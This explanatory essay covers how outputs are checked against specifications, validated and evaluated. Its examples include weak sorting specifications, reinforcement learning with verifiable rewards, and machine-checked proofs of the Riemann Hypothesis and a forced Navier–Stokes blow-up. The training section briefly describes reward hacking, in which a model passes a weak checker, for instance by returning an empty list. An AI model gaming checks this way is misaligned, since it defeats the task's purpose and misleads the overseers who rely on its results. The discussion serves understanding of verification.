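# Checking whether AI outputs meet specifications and judging whether they are good

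## Specification, verification, validation and evaluation

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces a computer program, a mathematical proof, a research proposal or a score for how likely a borrower is to default, somebody has to decide whether to accept it. People can often leave part of that decision to software by writing a *specification*, which states what the output must satisfy. Checking an output against the specification is *verification*. Even if the output passes, the specification may not capture what people wanted, and *validation* is checking whether it does. The output may also match everyone's wishes and still be useless or harmful. *Evaluation* is judging whether the output is good, with or without a written standard.

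Most of this vocabulary comes from software engineering, where engineers have never used it uniformly. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, a teaching module for Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, warned that the terms were often "confusing and conflicting". He used validation to mean testing finished software against its requirements, which is a kind of verification under the definitions above. In AI governance, verification has a further meaning. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes checking a system one controls from checking a system controlled by another party, where trust and incomplete information add difficulties.

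### Boehm's two questions, and a third

The usual way to distinguish verification from validation comes from Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American defence contractor TRW. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*, Boehm (1984) gave the question for verification as "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation as "am I building the right product?" The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats both questions.

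Pezzè and Young (2008) define the terms more exactly in *A Framework for Test and Analysis*. Verification compares two descriptions, such as a program and its design. Validation compares a description with people's actual needs, so it always involves human judgment and room for disagreement. They add that "specification" and "implementation" are roles that depend on the comparison. A detailed design is the implementation when an engineer checks it against the overall plan, and the specification when she checks the code against it.

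Every step in a long chain can therefore be verified as consistent with the step above it even when the top step is wrong. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing project where this happened. The team did exemplary top-down structured programming but had spent too little effort deciding what the top should be. The finished system was slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced.

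A third question is whether the product is worth building at all. Boehm had already raised it in the 1979 paper. He argued that an engineer's job goes beyond writing a correct program for an arbitrary set of specifications, because software ought to be "useful to man", meeting a human need at a cost people can afford. In *Value Based Software Engineering*, Boehm, Port and Sullivan later examined the causes of failure in a 1995 survey of several hundred software projects. Incomplete requirements accounted for 13.1% of the failures and "absence of need" for 7.5%. The survey is old and its categories are rough, but the two causes differ in kind, since better requirements might have rescued a project in the first group but not one whose product nobody needed.

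This third question is worth keeping separate from Boehm's second because different evidence settles them. Validating a specification means going back to the people who asked for the product and finding out what they had in mind. Evaluating the product requires knowing what happens when people use it, whom else it affects, and what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere, and the person who commissioned it may know none of this. The two questions could still be combined, since "the right product" might well mean a worthwhile one, and Pezzè and Young's phrase for the target of validation, the user's "real needs", suggests that reading.

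### Correct with respect to what?

Correctness is a relation between an output and a specification, and Pezzè and Young hold that we can judge a program correct only against a specification. They allow that a program can be incorrect by itself if it is ill-formed, and that a specification can be faulty by itself if its requirements conflict. Collofello reports the testing researcher William Howden's blunter view that there are no absolute proofs of correctness, only proofs that one description of a product is equivalent to another.

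Let S be the set of all pairs (x, y) such that the specification allows output y for input x. A program P is correct with respect to S if the pair (x, P(x)) belongs to S for every input x that the program has to handle. If S changes, P may stop being correct even though its code is the same.

Sorting, which *Djinnlang* (2026) calls the canonical example for any specification language, shows why the choice of S matters. Suppose a customer wants a function that sorts lists of numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order, with no item larger than the one after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list provably meets this specification on every input, because an empty list contains no neighbours in the wrong order.

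People write sorting specifications that require only that the output be in order. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI-written code, recommends testing a sorting function on thousands of random lists, but its sample test only compares each item of the result with the next. A program that always returns an empty list would pass. It would fail the test that the essay presents as the weaker method, which checks only that [1, 3, 2] becomes [1, 2, 3]. A similar mistake appears in *OESPA* (2013), which gives a formula that many readers would take for a specification of sorting three variables, and a program that satisfies it but leaves the variables holding 3, 1 and 2, numbers unrelated to their starting values.

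The specification should also require the output to contain the same items as the input. *Loop invariants* (2012) gives the standard form, in which the output is sorted and is a permutation of the input, with each item occurring as many times as before. A program that always returns an empty list now fails on every input except the empty list. If the specification didn't count occurrences, a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and pass.

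With both requirements in place, each input has only one correct answer. *Equivalence Checking of Non-deterministic Operations* (2019) proves this by induction. If two lists both meet the specification, each must begin with the smallest item, so their first items agree. The same argument applies to the rest of each list once that item is removed, and so on until both lists are empty. The proof depends on the items having a total order, meaning that for any two different items, one must come before the other. The *Djinnlang* verifier flags sorting specifications that don't meet this condition, which can easily fail in practice. If a clerk sorts customer records by age alone, two customers aged 40 can appear in either order. Both results are correct under the specification, even if the clerk expected alphabetical order within each age.

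Amending the sorting specification, however carefully, would not reveal whether anyone needed the list sorted. The customer may have wanted only the largest number, which a single pass through the list would have found, or the list may feed a monthly report that no one opens.

### Three gaps

The example contains three separate places where things can go wrong.

A test suite covers only a few of the infinitely many inputs in a specification such as "sorted, for every list". Pezzè and Young give the example of a program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers. It has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion a second would need about 585 years to get through them. (Their own figure of 30,000 years is too high, but exhaustive testing is impractical either way.) They call testing "optimistic" because it may accept a faulty program; many automatic analyses are "pessimistic" and may reject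 correct ones. When Howden tried eight testing and analysis methods on a set of programs with 28 errors, the best method detected 18, according to Boehm's 1979 account. A machine-checked proof, in which software confirms every logical step, closes most of the gap between the check and the specification because it covers all inputs at once.

A second gap lies between the specification and what people meant by it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one person expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and another, who wants every repeated number gone, expects [1, 3, 4]. Either reading makes a valid specification. Experts can miss this gap too. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common, which expert reviewers labelled "strong". It required only that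 every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats, so an empty list would always satisfy it, even when the two lists share elements.

Lahiri's remedy for such cases is to test the specification itself, using pairs of inputs and outputs known to be correct. A specification is *sound* with respect to those pairs if it accepts all of them. Its *completeness* is the share of deliberately corrupted outputs that it rejects. The ascending-order requirement for sorting is sound but far from complete, since it still accepts the result when half the items have been deleted. These measures exposed the flaw in the common-elements specification and several labelling errors that human reviewers had missed. But they depend on the quality of the examples, which have to come from someone who knows what is wanted. Lahiri concedes that the user is the only authority on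 whether a specification is correct.

Software can ask the user better questions. TiCoder, for example, looks for inputs on which several candidate programs disagree and asks the user which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the gain is large given that users only had to approve or reject a few tests.

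The remaining gap is between what people meant and what is good, and engineering practice tends to overlook it. *Value-Based Software Engineering*, a book chapter on the same programme as the paper by Boehm, Port and Sullivan, observes that much of the field treats every requirement and every defect as equally important, although most studies of why projects succeed point to questions of value. Results can also be good even though nobody verified them. Some early advocates of formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving programs correct, thought that engineers should not build systems they could not prove right. Boehm and colleagues reply that experience has refuted this view, since unproved software has created enormous value. They still see a place for proof where a product sells in volume and seldom changes, as with the software in a car's steering gear.

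### Kinds of specification

Specifications differ in how much they leave for someone to fill in later. A *formal statement*, written in mathematical notation or in a language that a computer can check, leaves the least room for dispute about its meaning. Boehm wrote in 1979 that formal specifications remove virtually all ambiguity but take more training and more time. For a messy real application, according to *The Specification Spectrum*, the full formal specification is often longer and harder to write than the program. Even a full formal specification covers only the properties its writers thought to include. The two-part definition of sorting, for example, defines the result exactly but sets no requirement for speed, so a program that takes a century to sort a thousand names meets it.

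A *test suite* is a collection of specific inputs and their expected outputs. Each test is precise, but the suite doesn't include the general rule behind them, so a programmer or a model has to guess it from the examples.

A *rubric* is a list of criteria, often with points attached, by which a person or a model grades an essay, a medical answer or a research plan. People use rubrics where no exact check exists, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes as the case for many instruction-following tasks. A criterion such as "explains the main risk clearly" leaves the grader to decide which risk is the main one and what counts as clear. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, shows the standard fix for vague wording. He replaces "real-time response to status queries" with limits of two seconds, ten seconds and two minutes for three types of query, which anyone can check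 with a clock. Whether two seconds is fast enough for the person waiting is a question of validation, which the precise wording makes easier to forget.

Pezzè and Young suggest dividing the work between a person and a program. Suppose a document must define all its significant terms in a glossary. No program can tell which terms are significant, so a person marks them, and a program then confirms that each marked term has an entry. The marking still requires judgment, but it is all in one place where somebody else can inspect it.

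*Legal rules* leave the most questions unsettled, partly on purpose, because legislators write for cases they cannot foresee. The standard example in legal philosophy is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The wording does not settle whether the ban covers an ambulance, a child's bicycle, or an army truck mounted on a plinth as a war memorial. A court decides that after the event, and it may consider what the rule was for. A program that runs a test suite cannot consider what the tests were for, so it accepts any output that passes them, even one that passes for a silly reason.

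### Training on checkable tasks

These distinctions matter for AI because developers now use the verdicts of automatic checks to train models. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) calls reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the dominant recipe for post-training, the stage after a language model has learned to predict text from a very large collection. The method suits tasks where software can settle whether an answer is right, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code that comes with tests, formal proofs and games among them. The model makes several attempts at one problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward, which in the simple form that *DéjàQ* (2026) sets out is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In a common version, which *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes, the training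 algorithm compares each attempt with the average for its group and adjusts the model to make better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, the average is 0.25, so the two passes are 0.75 above it and the six failures are 0.25 below. Over the whole of training, the algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of r − βD, where r is the reward, D measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. No term in this expression represents what whoever set the task meant. If the task is sorting and the checker tests only for ascending order, an attempt that returns the empty list gets the same reward of 1 as an attempt that sorts. *Soft-SVeRL* describes rewards from exact checkers as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the model. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for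 Provably Correct Code* disagrees, because a model can learn to obtain a favourable verdict by other means, a failure known as reward hacking. The objection is plainly right where the specification is as weak as the one for sorting.

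## What a passed check establishes: the machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

A machine-checked proof, which covers all inputs at once, is the strongest kind of verification now available. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a machine-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to about 17 million lines of code, far more than any person could read. A day later, the checking software's maintainers declared it correct.

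Human referees had struggled with much shorter proofs. According to Xataka, a Spanish technology site, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced in 1998 that they had proved Kepler's conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then began a project to check the proof by computer, which lasted from January 2003 to August 2014.

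### Statement, proof and kernel

Alpöge wrote his proof in Lean, a programming language in which theorems and their proofs are pieces of code. *The Math Is Haunted*, on the blog overreacted, introduces it with about the smallest theorem possible:

```
theorem two_eq_two : 2 = 2 := by
  sorry
```

The statement is the part between the colon and the `:=`, and the proof comes after `by`. Here the proof hasn't been written yet, and `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts with a warning so that people can sketch a long argument and fill in the gaps later. Replacing `sorry` with `rfl`, the rule that everything equals itself, completes the proof.

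Lean processes such a file in two stages. A large program, the elaborator, translates the author's shorthand into a minimal formal language. The much smaller kernel then checks the translation step by step. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who knows nothing about the business and only confirms that the accounts add up. In *Lean*, their lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The design tolerates faults in the elaborator and mistakes by the person or AI model that wrote the code, because nothing they produce counts as proved until the kernel accepts it.

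The kernel checks proofs much as most programming languages check data. These languages sort data into types, such as whole numbers and text, and reject a program that tries to multiply a name by three. In Lean, a statement is itself a type, and a proof is an item of that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, the kernel works out that f(a) has type B and accepts it as a proof of B. If a is a proof of something else, the types don't match and the kernel rejects the step. A proof that some property holds for every number n is also a function, which takes n and returns a proof for that n. The kernel checks this function once, with n left unspecified, so it doesn't have to test individual numbers.

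Every chain of such steps starts from axioms. *Did you prove it?*, a guide from the Lean community, permits three. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick an item from any collection known not to be empty. The third makes two items equal once a proof has grouped them together as equivalent. Authors can add their own axioms, including false ones. Somebody could declare the Riemann Hypothesis an axiom and "prove" it in one line, and the kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axiom. The command `#print axioms` would reveal this, since it lists every axiom on which a theorem depends. It also reveals an unfinished proof, because `sorry` works by adding an axiom called `sorryAx`.

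The guide also warns that it is easy to write a complicated statement and name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` when it is not the Riemann Hypothesis. The kernel will check a proof of that statement just the same.

### What the Riemann Hypothesis claims

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which assigns a value to complex numbers. A complex number has two parts, called real and imaginary, so each one corresponds to a point on a plane. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the function is the infinite sum

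ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and a standard technique extends it to every other point except s = 1. A zero is an input for which a function's value is 0. The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* gives the simple example of x − 4, which has a zero at 4. The zeta function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call trivial, and infinitely many others. Riemann's conjecture was that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2, which puts them on a single vertical line.

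The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers, and Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the formula is off by only 38,262. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted number of primes up to x is less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x above 2,657. At a trillion this limit is about 1.1 million, well above the actual error. The limit is more useful when x is so large that nobody can count the primes below it.

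Computers had tested the hypothesis for decades. The mathematician Michael Atiyah, whose claimed proof of 2018 was not accepted, said in a talk covered by Vice that it had been "verified numerically for millions and millions" of cases but not proved. Such tests could refute the hypothesis by finding a single zero off the line, but they could not prove it, because there are infinitely many zeros to check.

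A long run of successes can be badly misleading, as the same prime-counting formula shows. It predicts slightly too many primes for every large number anyone has tried, but John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it sometimes predicts too few, and that the error changes sign infinitely often. Mathematicians expect the first change near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶, far beyond any search. Software can likewise pass every test in a suite and still fail on an input that nobody tested, whereas a proof covers every case.

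### The four criteria

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 14 archive files with a four-page note. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives its size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026) reports that volunteers counted around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and found no explanatory comments. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge conceded in the note that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and said that the Lean code should settle any doubt. Anyone with a large enough computer could rerun the check. This matters because the announcement came a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which would be a good reason to distrust a claim that depended on the company's word.

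On 12 November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask of any proof described as verified in Lean. Alpöge's timeline dates the finished argument to 16 November, so Buzzard cannot have chosen the questions to suit it. The joint statement of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers them in turn. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

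**Is the statement right?** Alpöge used the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, which *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described more than a year before. It says that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. Only a person who knows both Lean and number theory can confirm that this is Riemann's conjecture. The reader has to know, for example, that Lean's natural numbers start at 0. If they started at 1, the formula −2(n + 1) would exclude −4, −6 and the rest but not −2, and the statement would be false, because −2 is a zero whose real part is not 1/2. Lean also requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib gives zeta a value at 1, where mathematicians leave it undefined. The condition that s is not 1 excludes that point. The same reader must then check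 the definition of the zeta function.

The code compiles if Lean processes every file without an error. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof file. Others can repeat the build because the test is mechanical and a Lean project records which software versions it needs.

**Does the code prove that statement?** Lean lets an author redefine familiar symbols, so a theorem can look like the Riemann Hypothesis but mean something else. To rule this out, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that imports nothing from Alpöge's library. Two independent tools, `comparator` and `con-leche`, then confirmed that his theorem was identical to it. This comparison is also mechanical, and its value depends entirely on the statement in that file. A result about the zeros of the zeta function, which Anthropic reported before Alpöge's announcement, passed `comparator`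 too, although it left the Riemann Hypothesis open.

Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, examined the exported proof to test whether it was valid. They worked on the export, which contains only data, because Lean source files can run programs while they compile, and a hostile author might use such a program to tamper with the checker.

Three of the four criteria are therefore mechanical, and the first requires expert reading. The experts only have to read a one-line statement and the definitions it depends on, because the kernel checks the 17 million lines.

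There is also an indirect way to test the reading. Maier reports that volunteers combined the new proof with an existing formalisation to derive Robin's inequality, which is known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. The inequality is the claim that the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than about 1.781 · n · ln(ln n). The number 5,040 just fails, since its divisors add up to 19,344 and the limit is about 19,237. Someone who cannot judge Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can still understand a claim about divisors. If the definition had been wrong in a way that mattered, the derivation would probably have failed.

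### The independent checks

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a running record of his own checks. All 175,187 modules (individual files) compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that he rebuilt the project on a machine cut off from the network and got a proof file whose 61.5 billion bytes all matched the first. A checker called nanoda, written in Rust, accepted the exported proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche needed about 3 minutes and 15 seconds, according to Head Topics. Another checker, lean4lean, at first stopped on five modules that exceeded its step limit, but they passed once Sutherland raised the limit.

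Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran a separate set of checks and described them on a web page, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026). He compiled every module, listed the axioms, replayed each module through Lean's kernel, and had nanoda check the 1,484,729 declarations on which the theorems depend. None of the four checks found an error. Rubinstein ran them with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an Anthropic product was involved in both the proof and its checking. The verdicts came from the kernels, however, and he published the scripts so that others could repeat the runs without Claude.

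Four of the five theorems extend the result to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The communities' certificate names only the original hypothesis. For the extension, Rubinstein shows each theorem's Lean statement and explains why it matches what mathematicians mean. The result does not cover the broader families of L-functions that people often include in the "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis".

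The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof. Maier's account suggests that this was slightly premature. He writes that on the morning of 22 November, the official kernel had accepted every module separately but had not finished checking the complete export. No check had rejected anything, and Maier attributes the delay to the size of the file.

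A shorter proof soon made that delay less important. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Anthropic colleagues and Claude, posted a rewritten version that proves the same five statements in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. Rubinstein's team checked it the next day. All 794 modules compiled, and after five hours `comparator` reported that six kernels had accepted the proof, including the official one in both its default and its stricter "paranoid" mode. His cluster did not allow the sandbox that normally isolates such a run from the rest of the machine, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. The short proof reworks the long one, so it is not an independent discovery, but confidence in the five theorems no longer depends on how any checker handles 17 million lines.

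The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, has not yet accepted the proof as one. It considers a solution only after a qualifying outlet has published it, two years have passed, and mathematicians worldwide have generally accepted it. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of its release, the institute could not have considered it before November 2028. Under its full rules (Clay Mathematics Institute, 2022), the institute alone decides whether a solution has won "general acceptance". *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) noted that the institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. In December its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from before AI and that "we haven't decided" about the prize, according to *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*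 (The Week). Mathematicians usually accept a proof after people have followed its argument, and nobody could yet explain this one from end to end.

### The logic, the checkers and the hardware

The website of Lean advertises that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". That is too strong, because a passed check still depends on several assumptions.

One assumption is that Lean's logic is consistent. If its rules and axioms led to a contradiction, they could be used to prove anything, and a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis would not show that it is true. The checkers con-leche and con-ron each come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. Mathematicians have no comparable proof of set theory's soundness that doesn't assume something at least as strong. But anyone who doubts the Riemann Hypothesis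 on this ground has the same reason to doubt most of modern mathematics.

The checkers may also contain mistakes. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* acknowledges that Lean has had bugs, and argues that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in a version written in another language. This argument is persuasive for programming slips but weaker for misunderstandings, since two programmers working from the same description of Lean's rules can misread it in the same way. The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron help with shared misreadings because they compare the checkers with set theory, not with each other.

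Finally, the computers have to run the programs correctly. A faulty memory chip could turn a rejection into an acceptance. For that to explain the results of November 2026, unrelated machines at MIT, at Waterloo and in dozens of other places would all have had to wrongly accept the proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything being wrong was "approximately zero". That seems a fair estimate, but it is about physical equipment, so nobody can derive it from the axioms of mathematics.

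### Fetzer's argument

James Fetzer, a philosopher of science, used this distinction as the basis for an attack on program verification in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (*Communications of the ACM*, 1988). Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had already challenged program verification in 1979, arguing that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, reusing and generalising it, and that proofs about programs are too long and dull to attract such attention. They added that for almost all theorems a full formal deduction would never take place. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) opens with that remark and then presents case studies in which authors were able to provide such a deduction.

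Fetzer raised a different objection, which still applies when proofs take less work to produce. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from premises about abstract objects. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract object, but a program running on a computer is a physical process. The claim that a particular machine will behave as the rules describe is about cause and effect, and only observation can support it. Fetzer concluded that guaranteeing a program's performance by proof was "not even a theoretical possibility".

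Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to complain that Fetzer's article attacked a position nobody held, since researchers in verification knew that their proofs did not cover the hardware. The logician Jon Barwise replied in 1989 that the gap Fetzer described exists in all applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge also reasons about a model, and nobody thinks the calculation is pointless. Defenders of verification can add that models improve. Researchers can extend a proof from the program to its compiler and then to the processor's design, and each extension leaves less to assume.

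A well-known error in binary search supports both Fetzer and his critics. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. Jon Bentley presented a version with a proof of correctness in *Programming Pearls* (1986). Twenty years later Joshua Bloch, an engineer at Google, reported that the version in Java's standard library, which followed the same design, failed on lists of more than about a billion items. The program finds the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. The proof treated positions as whole numbers with no upper limit, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. The proof was correct about its model and the program still failed, as Fetzer would have predicted. His critics would point out that a proof that modelled the machine's arithmetic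 would have exposed the error, which tests on lists of ordinary length had missed for years.

Proof cannot guarantee what a machine will do, as Fetzer argued, but his critics were right that this is no reason to give up proof. A test covers few inputs, but it runs the real program on a real machine, so it can reveal a fault in the compiler or the chip that a proof about the source code leaves out. Anyone who needs reliable software therefore has reason to use both proof and testing.

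The objection has much less force against the Riemann Hypothesis. The theorem is about numbers, which are abstract, so there is no physical object it could fail to match. Fetzer's gap appears only in the evidence, because "the kernel accepted the proof" describes an event on particular computers. In software verification, the gap is in the result itself. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, describe a system that translates cryptographic programs from Rust into Lean, where AI models write proofs and the kernel checks them. They say that the AI cannot compromise soundness, which is true for the theorems in Lean. But those theorems are about the Lean translation, so a user of the original program also has to trust the translation tools.

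A simpler problem is that customers can't tell from the word "verified" alone which parts of a system were verified. In October 2025, the company Succinct Labs announced a joint effort to verify in Lean all the core components of SP1 Hypercube, a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug in the system came to light, Gunton (2026) explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* that the work had established strong security properties for certain parts of the system.

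## Whether the specification says what was meant: the Navier–Stokes proof

The Riemann Hypothesis fits on one line, and mathematicians agreed on what it meant long before anyone wrote it in Lean. The Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems, has a longer statement with several parts. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved the problem and released a machine-checked proof. Mathematicians soon began to argue about whether OpenAI had solved the problem they cared about, which they could dispute even if the proof had no errors.

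### The equations and the four statements

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. They treat the fluid as continuous, with a velocity u and a pressure p at every point, and ignore the molecules. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f,  div u = 0.

The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side is the sum of the forces on it: friction (proportional to the viscosity ν), pressure differences, and any outside force f, such as gravity. The second equation means that as much fluid flows into any region as flows out.

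A fluid's motion is smooth if its velocity can be differentiated any number of times. The open question was whether motion that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever, or whether the speed at some point can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. No real fluid can move infinitely fast. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the answer has no immediate practical consequences because real fluids are made of molecules.

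Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description of the problem in 2000. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, asks for a proof of any one of four statements.

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth starting velocity has a solution that stays smooth for ever |
| B | Repeating in every direction | None | Same as A |
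| C | Unbounded | Any smooth force the solver chooses | For some starting velocity and some force, no solution stays smooth for ever |
| D | Repeating in every direction | Any smooth force the solver chooses | Same as C |

In A and C, the starting velocity must also die away quickly with distance, and the fluid's energy must stay bounded. The force in C must fade with distance and time.

If A is false, then C is true, because some starting velocity has no lasting smooth solution when the force is zero, and zero counts as a smooth force. But C being true doesn't make A false. C might be true only because of a nonzero force, and A could then be true as well. A proof of C therefore earns the prize under the official text but leaves A open. Fefferman explains that he offered four statements to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem".

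### Blow-up with a smooth force

OpenAI claims C and D. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 AI agents reached the proof roughly 88 hours after the first agents started, and that GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force makes it form a vortex that spirals inward, stretches along its axis and speeds up until the velocity at one point becomes infinite.

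D lets the solver choose the force but requires it to stay smooth for all time. Without that requirement, the solver could push all of a fluid in repeating space in one direction with force 1/(1 − t)² at time t. Every part of the fluid would then move at speed t/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1, but so does the force. OpenAI stresses that its proof does not put in an infinite force by hand.

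The proof works backwards. It starts with a velocity that blows up, and the equations then give the force needed to produce it:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u − νΔu + ∇p.

Anyone can do this for any incompressible flow. The hard part is making the terms on the right, which become enormous near the moment of blow-up, cancel so closely that the remainder is smooth. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, rewrote this part of OpenAI's paper for human readers. They begin with a vortex that is symmetrical about an axis and keeps nearly the same shape as it shrinks. The remainder for this vortex includes a stress too irregular to belong to a smooth force. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (Lei and Ren, 2026) adds small, rapidly oscillating pulses of motion. The momentum these pulses carry cancels the stress on average, and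 further corrections leave a smooth force.

The energy stays finite because the fast region shrinks so quickly. According to *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, 2026), when the time left before blow-up falls to a hundredth of its earlier value, the speed rises about tenfold and the region's width and length each shrink about tenfold. Energy is proportional to the square of the speed times the volume, so it falls to roughly 100/1,000, or a tenth, of its earlier value. As blow-up approaches, the region's energy therefore falls towards zero even though the speed grows without limit.

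### A loophole, or the problem as set?

Most experts had been thinking about the problem without the force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026), Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago said that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem for the equations was not. Without a force, the only choice is the starting velocity, and the equations determine everything after that. The terms have to cancel exactly, because there is no force to absorb a remainder. Any blow-up would then come from the fluid itself, while the blow-up in OpenAI's proof depends on a force designed to produce it.

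Constantin and colleagues sharpened the objection by proving that OpenAI's construction cannot work without the force. They consider flows that, like that construction, have particular rates of growth near the blow-up point and a central core that is perfectly symmetrical about an axis. If the force is analytic in space, as a zero force is, then the velocity is also analytic in space at each moment before blow-up. An analytic function's values in any small region determine its values everywhere, which is not true of smooth functions in general. Since the core looks the same after any rotation about the axis, the whole flow must too. They show that a flow with that much symmetry and those growth rates cannot blow up.

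The theorem excludes only constructions that have both features, so an unforced flow without them might still blow up. Howlett went further than the theorem, reporting that it meant OpenAI's method could never answer the question mathematicians really care about. Constantin and colleagues say they have not verified OpenAI's proof.

Howlett calls the force highly contrived, and it is certainly artificial, but many other forces may also cause blow-up. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) describes how to take an ordinary smooth flow, clear a small region inside it, and insert a shrunken copy of OpenAI's blow-up there, changing the force to allow for the insertion. If closeness between forces is measured loosely enough, there are forces that cause blow-up arbitrarily close to any given force. This is false under stricter measures, so how rare these forces are depends on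 how closeness is measured.

OpenAI can reply that the official text is the specification and that its proof meets it. The text supports this, because Fefferman set the force to zero in A and B but allowed it in C and D, and that difference is unlikely to be a mistake. He told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". Diego Córdoba, who with Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method of building forces to cause blow-up, pointed out to Howlett that every fluid we know of is under some outside force. Howlett's statement that the language model found and exploited the loophole is misleading. OpenAI reports that its staff assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so people chose the forced version as a target, and it was one of the options in the official text.

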